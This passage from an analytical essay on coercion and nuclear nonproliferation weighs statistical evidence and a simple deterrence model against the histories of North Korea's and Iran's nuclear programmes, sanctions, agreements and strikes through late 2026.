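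The statistical evidence for Petrovics's conclusion is weaker than it appears in the summary. Only 26 country-years in the table involved an explicit military threat, and six of those (23 percent) preceded an expansion. At the usual rate, about four would have, so the difference is about two cases. After controlling for other policies and the period, Petrovics finds no statistically significant effect of nuclear sanctions in either direction.

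Military disputes significantly raise the odds of both expansion and roll-back, by factors of about 1.9 and 2.8 respectively. On these figures, force is at least as likely to help as to backfire. But states faced such disputes in almost three quarters of the years studied, and many of the disputes must have been ordinary quarrels that had nothing to do with stopping a nuclear programme.

Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements have the clearest benefit, multiplying the odds of roll-back by about 1.8. But the sample includes countries that nobody was trying to disarm. Petrovics's appendix lists 103 country-years of roll-back, and 58 of them belong to the five recognised nuclear powers, including 19 to the United States. Closing an old American plutonium plant counts as roll-back, even though the United States kept its weapons. The same five countries have also signed many civilian nuclear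 agreements as suppliers. Unless the data separate suppliers from recipients, part of the apparent benefit may arise because countries with large nuclear industries both sell abroad and retire old plants.

Cause and effect are also hard to tell apart, even with a year between policy and response. Governments tend to sign agreements with states already inclined to cooperate and to threaten those that have refused everything else. Petrovics estimates that a cooperative package would have raised Iran's odds of roll-back in 2005 by more than 40 percent. If Iran's starting chance were the sample average of about 8 percent a year, the package would have raised it to about 11 percent, a useful gain, but failure would still have been much more likely.

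Even if these findings are correct, they do not contradict Miller. Petrovics studied only states with programmes, so the data exclude any government that a threat deterred from starting one, and Petrovics acknowledges that coercion may deter onlookers. The same sanction may strengthen the target's resolve while deterring other states. A great power might then rationally impose a sanction that it expects to deter other governments but not to stop the programme already under way.

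### A law can make a threat believable, but not a promise

By requiring penalties, the American laws raised q, the chance that a state would suffer if it went ahead, but they did much less to lower r, the chance that it would suffer even if it held back. A president who wants to reward compliance may need Congress to lift sanctions, and the next president can reimpose them.

Miller wrote the 2019 CNAS warning about American promises discussed earlier, which qualifies the more optimistic findings of 2014. Miller recommended giving Congress a chance to vote down nuclear agreements at the outset, so that it would be less likely to undermine the ones it let through. Miller also recommended making sanctions relief quick enough for the other side to notice, and suggested putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes, which might mean lifting sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons.

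Anderson, Bell and Tretter similarly attribute the success of American policy to the country's material power and to agreement between its political parties. Material power gave the United States something to withhold, and agreement between the parties made its long-term commitments believable. Economic strength cannot replace that agreement if a foreign government expects the next administration to break the deal.

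## North Korea: threats against a regime that fears for its survival

The United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan with the loss of loans, reactor fuel, arms and military protection, but it gave North Korea almost nothing that it could withdraw. The United States and North Korea had fought each other from 1950 to 1953, and the war ended in an armistice without a peace treaty. North Korea's rulers also had to consider that Washington might want them out of power whatever they did about plutonium.

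Regime insecurity, a government's fear of being overthrown from abroad or at home, raises both B, the value of the weapon, and r, the chance of punishment even after stopping. In the first worked example, V was 8 and stopping reduced the chance of punishment by 0.7, so the threatened loss had to exceed about 11.4. If fear of invasion raises B from 20 to 30, V becomes 13 and the threatened loss has to exceed 18.6. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5 instead, stopping reduces the chance of punishment by only 0.3, and the threatened loss has to exceed 26.7. Both changes together raise the threshold to about 43, nearly four times the original, because their effects multiply.

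A settlement is even harder to reach when the regime also fears being overthrown at home. A foreign promise not to invade doesn't protect it from a revolt, and the trade, investment and visiting inspectors that usually come with a settlement can weaken a closed government's control.

### What the 1994 agreement froze

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Clinton administration threatened to seek UN sanctions. *Getting the Balance Right* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) reports that former President Jimmy Carter intervened as tensions rose, and that the two governments then negotiated the Agreed Framework. They signed it in Geneva on 21 October 1994.

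According to KEDO, the consortium that carried out the deal, North Korea agreed to freeze a working 5-megawatt reactor, an unfinished 50-megawatt reactor and a partly built reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, as well as a 200-megawatt reactor under construction at Taechon. The small reactor could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The two larger ones, which North Korea never finished, would together have had fifty times its electrical capacity, so they might have supplied material for dozens of bombs a year.

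Under the terms in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material, with a total capacity of 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, the United States would supply heavy oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. Both sides would reduce trade barriers within three months and move towards full diplomatic relations.

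The order of the steps limited how much each side had to trust the other. North Korea had to stop its reactors within a month, under IAEA monitoring, but it could keep them until the new ones were complete. It did not have to account fully for its past nuclear work until a significant part of the new project was built, and the United States would deliver the key nuclear components only after it had done so.

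The 1994 Agreed Framework still had gaps. It covered uranium enrichment only indirectly, through a pledge to implement a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced it. The United States promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but these would have done little to reassure a government that feared a conventional invasion or a slow economic strangling. The spent fuel from the small reactor also stayed in North Korea, whereas the United States had made Taiwan ship its spent fuel out.

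### The breakdown

North Korea kept its promise to stop producing plutonium, according to Millar and colleagues, but secretly pursued uranium enrichment. The United States was also falling short on its commitments. Republicans in Congress opposed the deal, oil arrived late, and diplomatic relations did not improve, partly because of North Korea's provocations. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors in August 2002, a few months before they were due to be finished.

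By then President George W. Bush had grouped North Korea with Iraq and Iran in an "axis of evil". In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korean officials about enrichment and believed the officials had admitted it, but North Korea later denied the admission. The oil shipments stopped in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, ten weeks before the United States invaded Iraq.

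North Korea then restarted the small reactor and reprocessed about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which had been in storage since 1994 and held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. It could do this because the freeze had stopped new production but left the existing fuel in the country.

It is hard to say who wrecked the agreement. The secret enrichment may show that North Korea never meant to disarm, or it may equally have been insurance because the government expected the Americans to renege. Both explanations fit a high r, and the government could have had both motives.

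### A bank, a test and a second freeze

The next attempt also involved China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. In a joint statement of 19 September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and programmes. The United States said it had no intention of attacking North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons, a broader promise than the one it made in 1994.

Four days before that statement, the US Treasury had named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank's North Korean accounts, worth about $25 million, were soon frozen, and banks elsewhere began to refuse North Korean business. American officials described this as law enforcement against counterfeiting and laundering. North Korea's leaders may have seen it as proof that nuclear concessions would not end the pressure, because Washington had other grounds for applying it. When two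 sides have several disputes, a promise that covers only one of them does little to lower r.

North Korea boycotted the talks and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but the United States also returned to negotiations and helped North Korea get the $25 million back. In July 2007 North Korea shut the Yongbyon reactor again. The episode is poor evidence that financial pressure only hardened the regime. North Korea may have learned that a nuclear test would bring the United States back to negotiations with a better offer.

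The second bargain collapsed over verification, and inspectors left for good in April 2009. North Korea did not restart the reactor until 2013, but well before that it had found another way to make bomb material. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a modern uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

### Sanctions on trade, and the offer at Hanoi

Until 2016, most UN measures targeted weapons, technology and luxury goods. After North Korea's fourth nuclear test in January 2016, the Security Council began to sanction the wider economy. By the end of 2017, it had banned exports of coal, iron, textiles and seafood, capped imports of refined oil and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home.

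By South Korean estimates, North Korea's legal exports fell by 86 percent under sanctions in 2018, to about $240 million, and its economy shrank by about 4 percent. Millar and colleagues write that the economy grew modestly despite the sanctions, but the World Bank series they cite is for South Korea. Their account of sanctions evasion is better supported. North Korea relied on lax Chinese enforcement, front companies and money stolen by hackers.

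Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. At Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex. His foreign minister said North Korea wanted relief in return from the civilian parts of five UN resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017. American officials replied that the deal would lift nearly all the sanctions that mattered while leaving the finished weapons and at least one other enrichment site untouched. The summit ended without an agreement.

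The request is some of the best evidence that the trade sanctions hurt. Kim could have asked for a peace treaty or the departure of American troops, but he asked for relief from the measures that had cut his exports. In return he offered to give up a large part of his production capacity but none of his existing weapons, which shows how much he valued that relief.

### The arsenal and the law in late 2026

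Estimates of the arsenal vary because outsiders have to infer its size from how much plutonium and enriched uranium North Korea could have made. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that North Korea had around 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, with enough material for at least 90. The institute's estimate a year earlier was 50, according to *President Lee* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). In April the head of the IAEA put the number at only "a few dozen", according to *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (BusinessWorld, 2026). South Korea's defence minister has cited private estimates of 80 to 120. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) gives the highest figure, more than double the usual ones.

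There is less doubt that the arsenal is growing. In June 2026 Kim said that North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to IANS's *North Korea's Kim inspects new nuclear facility, vows to 'exponentially' bolster arsenal* (2026). Kim may have been boasting, but the IAEA has since identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for 28 cascades of centrifuges, as ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the country's capacity at 7 to 18 more weapons a year. An arsenal of 60 would double in under nine years at the lower rate and in little more than three at the higher rate.

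In September 2022, North Korea also passed a law that declared its nuclear status irreversible and set out when it might use the weapons. The law allows their use if an attack on the leadership is under way or judged imminent, and it orders an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. These clauses are what one would expect from rulers who fear for their own lives. The constitution has included the country's nuclear policy since 2023. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that a further revision, adopted in March 2026 and published that November, strengthened Kim's authority over the nuclear forces and dropped the goal of reunification with the South.

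Kim controls the parliament and could have these laws repealed quickly, so they are a weak legal commitment. They do make a reversal more embarrassing, and official statements have left little room for one. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, said that North Korea was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (quoted in Hou (2026), *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*). Days later a deputy told the UN General Assembly that the country's nuclear status was permanently fixed, "both physically and legally" (The Korea Times (2026), *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*). In November Kim said that he would treat any attempt to deny that status as "an open declaration of war" (The Jerusalem Post, *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*).

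Han thinks the arsenal has gone beyond its original purpose of protecting the regime and now serves to coerce South Korea and fight a war there. North Korean forces have rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases and ports, and long-range missiles could make the United States hesitate to intervene. The exercises do not prove Han's view, because a weak army facing a much richer enemy might prepare in the same way for defence. But if Han is right, even a fully credible promise of safety would no longer persuade the regime to give up its weapons, because they now bring benefits that safety would not replace.

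### What Pyongyang says about Iraq and Libya

North Korean officials have explained their refusal to disarm by pointing to other governments that gave up weapons programmes. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry said that disarming through inspections invites war rather than preventing it. In March 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, the ministry called the agreement under which Muammar Gaddafi had surrendered his nuclear programme a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. After North Korea's January 2016 nuclear test, the state news agency said that Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear ambitions.

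In spring 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. Trump disowned the idea, but added that what happened to Gaddafi would probably happen to Kim if Kim did not make a deal. Trump meant to press Kim to agree, but Gaddafi had agreed to give up his nuclear program, so Kim had good reason to take the remark as a warning against disarming.

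These statements cannot explain why the programme began, because North Korea had been working on it for decades before either ruler fell. They suggest why it continues, but only weakly, because a government that wanted nuclear weapons for prestige or extortion would also say it needed them for survival, the one motive foreigners might excuse. North Korea's demands in negotiations are somewhat better evidence. In negotiating the 1994 and 2005 agreements, it used bargaining power to seek security assurances when it could have pressed for more oil or money. But it violated both agreements, so the assurances either failed to convince it or were never the main thing it wanted.

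Kim still gives the same reason. In November 2026 he said that the military build-up by "enemy states" was "posing a real threat" to the country's security, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026).

### Did pressure harden the regime?

Millar and colleagues see a tit-for-tat pattern since the 1990s, in which conciliation led to improvement and confrontation to hostility. If pressure hardened the regime, nuclear work should have sped up after new pressure and slowed when pressure eased.

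Sanctions and nuclear progress rose together, but this is weak support for the claim because the Security Council usually acted after a test. Pressure that did not follow a test is better evidence. North Korea left the treaty within two months of the oil stopping in November 2002, and it tested a device within thirteen months of the Treasury's action against the bank in 2005. Both responses fit the claim, but they also fit a government that escalates in order to bargain. The opposite prediction, that the program slows when pressure eases, fits the evidence less well. North Korea pursued enrichment in secret while the United States was sending it oil. Its arsenal has also grown from nearly three dozen weapons in mid-2019, according to Millar and colleagues, to about 60, while enforcement of the sanctions was weakening.

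North Korea wanted the bomb before anyone imposed sanctions over it. It began building its small reactor around 1980, and Washington first threatened sanctions over the programme in 1993. One rival explanation is therefore that pressure made little difference either way. But the North had already faced other kinds of pressure when the programme began. The United States threatened to use nuclear weapons during the Korean War, embargoed the North's trade and kept nuclear weapons in the South from 1958 to 1991.

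However, bargains did slow the program, which they should not have done if the regime had been determined from the start to build as many bombs as it could. The first freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, during which the small reactor alone could have produced enough for about eight bombs, and it ended work on the two most important reactors. The second freeze kept the small reactor idle for several more years. Reardon's finding that inducements succeeded has a limit, though, because North Korea traded away plutonium production while secretly building an enrichment program to replace it.

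### Guns aimed at Seoul

Another explanation is that the United States could never credibly threaten force. Seoul lies within about 50 kilometres of the border, in range of North Korean artillery. This gives North Korea counter-leverage, meaning the ability to do harm in return, although the harm would fall mainly on an American ally. In 1994 the Pentagon prepared a plan to strike Yongbyon. Officials believed the strike would succeed but would probably start a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. They chose sanctions and then talks instead.

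If the artillery threat to Seoul deterred an American attack, the United States should have held back even before North Korea had a bomb, and it did. It attacked Iraq, Libya and later Iran, none of which could do comparable damage to an ally's capital at the outset. But artillery does not explain why economic pressure failed, since North Korea could never credibly threaten to shell Seoul over a ban on coal exports.

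North Korea's artillery also raises a problem for the argument from regime insecurity. North Korea would keep the guns if it gave up its nuclear weapons, so they should lower r as well as q. A regime that could already deter an invasion had less need of a bomb and less to fear from disarming. The most likely answer is that artillery deters only some of what the rulers fear. It would be little use against a sudden strike on the leadership, or against a foreign intervention during an uprising, when commanders might doubt that firing on Seoul would save anyone. The automatic-strike clause in the 2022 law directly addresses the first fear. Conventional forces also age, and North Korea cannot afford to keep up with the South's.

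### Chinese and Russian support

The remaining rival explanation is that other countries replaced some of what sanctions took away. Such support lowers L, and it also lowers q when the supporter can veto new sanctions. If this explains the failure, North Korea should have become more willing to bargain when China enforced the sanctions, and less willing when it stopped.

The record fits fairly well with the view that Chinese economic pressure pushed Kim to negotiate. China accounts for more than 80 percent of North Korea's foreign trade, according to Millar and colleagues, and it enforced the export bans most strictly in late 2017 and 2018. Kim suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018 and attended the Hanoi summit the next year. The timing is not conclusive, because he had already declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, and a ruler with a working deterrent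 can negotiate at less risk.

North Korea closed its own border in January 2020 because of the pandemic, and trade with China fell by about 80 percent that year, yet the weapons work continued. The regime could evidently survive a deeper loss of trade than the sanctions had caused. But it chose this loss and could end it when it liked, so the episode does not show how Kim would respond if Beijing imposed the same loss and set conditions for lifting it.

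China has never done that for long. Its leaders do not want a collapse on their border or a united Korea allied with the United States, and Han adds that they see the arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence. North Korea is at least as dependent as South Korea was in 1975, but it depends on a country that does not want to use its leverage. A measure of how much a state relies on foreigners would not show this difference.

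China and Russia have given North Korea more support since the Hanoi summit. Both voted for the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, but in May 2022 they vetoed new ones. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions violations and signed a treaty with Pyongyang that Han describes as a de facto alliance. Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026. In November Kim ignored an offer from Trump to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). In 2019 he had spent more than two days on a train to Hanoi to ask for sanctions relief. He now needs that relief less, but he may also have ignored Trump because he has more warheads and because he left Hanoi with nothing.

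## Iran: pressure, a bargain and its collapse

Iran, unlike North Korea, had sanctions relief for long enough to show how it would respond. From January 2016 it kept strict limits on its nuclear work, and the United States lifted most of the sanctions it had promised to lift. In 2018 the United States restored them, although Iran was still complying. Nobody seriously doubted during these years that Washington could hurt Iran's economy, but complying stopped protecting Iran from this in 2018. Iran is therefore the closest thing in the nuclear record to a test of assurance, the promise that a state that complies will not be punished.

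### The halt of 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then found more work that Iran had not declared. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol.

In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military bodies had been developing nuclear weapons on government orders until that autumn, when Tehran halted the work. The Energy Department and the Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme. In 2005 the agencies had been just as confident that Iran was determined to build a bomb. The IAEA also concluded, in 2015, that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, with some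 scattered work afterwards. Iran denies having had such a programme.

The agencies attributed the halt mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure. They inferred that Iran weighed what it could gain and lose, and was not rushing to a weapon regardless of the consequences. That seems reasonable, but the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 complicates the explanation. The invasion showed Iran's rulers how much they could lose. It also removed Saddam Hussein, whose war against Iran in the 1980s had given them one of their best reasons to want a bomb. In the stopping condition, L rose and B fell within a few weeks, so we cannot separate their effects by looking at the timing of the halt.

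Pressure probably led Iran to halt weapon design in 2003, without anyone bombing a nuclear site. But this was a limited concession, because weapon design was the hardest part of the programme to explain as civilian and among the easiest to restart. Iran kept its centrifuges and resumed enrichment in January 2006. The National Intelligence Council warned that only a political decision would plausibly keep Iran from a bomb, and that such a decision was "inherently reversible".

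The suspension also did little to build Iran's trust in bargains. The Europeans offered talks on trade and technology, but the United States opposed any Iranian enrichment. Iranian hardliners later cited the suspension as proof that concessions brought only more demands.

### Sanctions and the bargain of 2015

The first UN sanctions, from 2006, mostly covered nuclear and missile goods. Much heavier measures followed between 2010 and 2013. The Security Council widened its sanctions in June 2010, a US law of December 2011 exposed foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil to penalties, and the European Union stopped buying the oil in July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, said in April 2015 that Iran had lost more than $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012.

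The programme grew despite the sanctions. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as in mid-2010, and it had been enriching some uranium to 20 percent. But it also converted part of that 20 percent material into a form meant for reactor fuel, which kept the rest below the amount that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had publicly treated as a red line. Iran was apparently taking some care not to provoke an attack.

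In July 2015 Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main limits were:

- enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, for 15 years;
- a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium compound, or about 203 kilograms of uranium, for 15 years;
- 5,060 older centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz, for 10 years, and no enrichment at the underground Fordow plant for 15.

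Iran also shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, disabled the core of a reactor suited to making plutonium and accepted the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

Sanctions relief began in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps under the deal. The European Union ended its oil embargo, and the United States stopped penalising foreign companies for most trade with Iran. Oil exports recovered to more than 2 million barrels a day, and the economy grew by more than 10% in the following Iranian year. But the United States kept its own trade ban and its sanctions over missiles, terrorism and human rights, so large foreign banks mostly stayed away. Congress had not repealed the underlying laws, and the president was suspending them with waivers that a successor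 could decline to renew.

### What produced the deal

Iran compromised soon after its oil revenue collapsed, which supports the case for sanctions. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 on a promise to repair the economy and end Iran's isolation, and an interim nuclear deal followed in November. But sanctions had already been tightening for years, and Iran had responded by adding centrifuges.

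Others credit the 2015 deal to an American concession. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, American negotiators indicated that they would consider letting Iran keep a limited enrichment programme. Iran had offered the Europeans limited enrichment in 2005, and they had turned it down. On this view, Iran accepted roughly what it had wanted all along, and eight years of pressure achieved very little. That goes too far, because Iran gave up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges in 2015, although it had hardly any in 2005 and had built most of them while under pressure.

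Rouhani's election clearly helped the talks, which moved much faster once he and his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replaced officials who had often used meetings to make speeches. But the first secret meeting in Oman took place in 2012, under the previous president, after the contacts were allowed by Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had the final say on nuclear policy. Voters also chose Rouhani partly because sanctions had damaged the economy, much as Israeli voters had replaced Shamir in 1992, so some of the election's effect on the talks came from the sanctions.

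The concession on enrichment was probably necessary, since Iran had refused to abandon enrichment even when its exports fell by more than half. It lowered the right side of the stopping condition by reducing what Iran had to give up. Sanctions made relief worth having, and probably got Washington tighter limits than it could have got without them. It is harder to know whether Iran would have accepted similar limits in 2005, before most of the sanctions and centrifuges existed.

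### Punishment during compliance

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its armed allies abroad. By November the United States had restored the sanctions it had lifted. IAEA inspectors found that Iran stayed within the main limits for more than a year after the withdrawal, while the Europeans tried, without much success, to keep trade going.

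In the stopping condition, r had risen to match q, so a larger threatened loss would not have helped. The Trump administration did offer relief in return for a much longer list of concessions, including an end to enrichment. But, as in Schelling's example, this demanded the second mile from a country that had just moved back the first.

In June 2019, weeks before Iran exceeded the stockpile limit, Miller warned in a piece for CNAS that sanctions lose their value when targets cannot trust American promises. Miller quoted Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions official, on targets who conclude that "there is almost nothing that they can do" to satisfy the governments imposing sanctions.

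Iran is the most convincing of Miller's four examples. The United States kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its banned weapons, but Iraq had also obstructed inspectors. North Korea had cheated on the 1994 agreement, and NATO's attack on Libya came eight years after Libya's deal, during a civil war. The United States ended its agreement with Iran on its own initiative, while inspectors were confirming that Iran was keeping it.

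Iran then expanded its stockpile. The figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports and give the weight of the uranium itself.

| Date | All enriched uranium (kg) | Enriched up to 60 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 149 | 0 |
| November 2019 | 372 | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 | 0 |
| November 2021 | 2,490 | 18 |
| October 2022 | 3,674 | 62 |
| October 2023 | 4,487 | 128 |
| October 2024 | 6,604 | 182 |
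| June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 |

By June 2025 Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was nearly fifty times the 2015 limit. The stock at 60 percent, shown in the right-hand column, matters more for a bomb. By the rough count used earlier, a plant has to remove about 988 of every thousand atoms to reach 60 percent, and only four more to reach 90. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms at 60 percent could yield one weapon if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

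The timing only partly supports reading the table as evidence that pressure hardened Iran. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, three months after President Joe Biden took office offering to revive the agreement. Enforcement of the oil sanctions loosened in the following years, and the stockpile continued to grow. Critics of Biden conclude that Iran was exploiting weakness. But pressure had not stopped when Biden took office, even if its form had changed. An Iranian law passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist had already required enrichment to 20 percent, and the step to 60 percent came days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel.

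Iran may also have expanded its enrichment to gain bargaining power. It enriched uranium to 60 percent openly, under inspection, and stopped short of 90 percent, which suited pressing other governments for a deal better than rushing for a bomb. In the negotiations of 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later US president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give. Iran had further demands, so this was not the only reason the talks failed, but the 2018 withdrawal still made a deal harder to reach after Trump had left office.

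### Attacks during negotiations

In early 2025 Trump restored what he called maximum pressure and wrote to Khamenei, proposing talks and threatening military action if they failed. Khamenei refused at first but reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. In this case, fear of losing power, which also gives a regime reason to want a weapon, led Iran to negotiate.

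The two sides met five times that spring and disagreed mainly over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters, the agency had planned to inspect the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, two days before a sixth round of talks was due. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed on the 24th.

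The attack weakened the case of any Iranian official who had recommended talks as a way to avoid one, even though Iran was not being punished for complying. It had not accepted the main American demand, and Israel and the United States could also argue that Trump's two-month deadline had passed.

The strikes also reduced outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear program. In November 2024, inspectors were regularly visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, according to IAEA (2024). After the June war, Iran passed a law halting cooperation beyond its basic safeguards obligations until its nuclear sites were assured of protection, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. IAEA (2025) reports that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities but could not enter the bombed ones.

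In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the 2015 agreement that let any party restore UN sanctions if Iran seriously broke its commitments. Six Security Council resolutions came back into force at the end of September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. The Europeans had a far stronger case than Trump had in 2018, because Iran was by then far outside the agreement's limits. But Iran lost the last important part of the relief it had bargained for in 2015.

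### A war and a memorandum

On 28 February 2026, after three more weeks of talks, the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and American officials said regime change was one of their aims. This gave Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, more reason to keep a possible deterrent.

This time Iran used its counter-leverage. It fired missiles and drones at American allies in the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The United States blockaded Iran in turn. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum's text is in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

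The memorandum gave Iran some relief before a nuclear settlement. The United States was to immediately start lifting the blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil sales. It also promised not to attack or threaten Iran. In return, Iran reopened the strait, repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its programme as it was. It also agreed in principle to at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The rest, including the future of enrichment and a permanent end to sanctions, depended on a final deal the two sides meant to reach within 60 days.

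Washington could easily withdraw the relief. The Treasury's oil licence ran only to 21 August, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). An American official quoted in *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* said the Iranians had conceded that "they wouldn't get any money unless they performed". Short waivers let Washington hold Iran to its side of a bargain, but they don't protect Iran if Washington changes its mind, as it did in 2018.

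Davenport also reports that Trump threatened to resume the attacks if there was no deal, in apparent violation of the ceasefire. Iran damaged the bargain too. The United States blamed it for drone attacks on two ships within two weeks and retaliated. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after further Iranian attacks on shipping.

The episode suggests that Iran got early oil relief after closing the strait, without first giving up any uranium. It does not suggest that pressure had made Iran unwilling to bargain. But if Iranian leaders now believe that the ability to do harm brings relief more reliably than compliance does, they will value the next American promise less.

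### What force had changed by late 2026

Force can destroy a country's capacity, delay its programme or change its government's decision, and success at one does not guarantee the others.

The loss of capacity is the best established. Murphy reports that the 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the 2026 war brought further attacks on nuclear facilities. But nobody outside Iran has been able to account for the uranium enriched to 60 percent since June 2025. EU (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board in September, put that stockpile at 440 kilograms and said inspectors had been unable to inspect any sites in the latest reporting period. In the following quarter they visited only the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing had not damaged, and they still had not inspected the new plant at Isfahan.

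Delay is harder to measure. After the 2025 strikes, American estimates of the setback ranged from a few months to about two years. Its length depends on whether Iran can recover its uranium, has spare centrifuges and wants to hurry. Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs so little further work that a small hidden plant could bring it to weapons grade. Any delay is also temporary unless the attacker uses the time to reach a settlement or is willing to strike again, and the war of 2026 began only eight months after the first ceasefire.

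There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb, or that bombing persuaded it to give up the option. Many Iranian politicians now argue openly for a weapon. In September 2025, according to Iran International, 71 members of parliament called for a review of defence doctrine. They argued that Khamenei's religious ruling had concerned the use of nuclear weapons, and that building them as a deterrent was "another matter". Khamenei has since died in an American and Israeli attack.

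Iran was still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in late 2026, but its officials deliberately left its future membership in doubt. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September. In October the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran was a member "for now" and called the debate about leaving very serious. According to Sputnik Iran's *بقائی* (2026), he complained that Iran had kept its commitments and come under military attack anyway. Given the IAEA board's finding, his claim of full compliance is false, but the grievance is easy to understand.

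These statements may be partly for foreign audiences. Analysts told DW that threatening to leave the treaty may give Iran more leverage than leaving. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security committee, said Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from higher officials. He thought it should leave only once it had a weapon, because announcing an exit beforehand would bring further harm, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). If the leadership shares this view, the threat of attack still deters an open move towards a bomb but does much less to discourage a secret one.

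By 21 November the talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, and mediators were warning of renewed fighting, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Ten days earlier, the secretary of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, had repeated that the material would not leave the country under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 Iran had shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief that lasted little more than two years. Diluting the uranium inside Iran would reduce the immediate danger and could satisfy the minimum in the June memorandum. But Iran could enrich it again if the United States broke another agreement, which gives Iran good reason to insist on keeping it and the United States good reason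 to want it removed.

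## Cases that break the pattern: Pakistan, Israel and Libya

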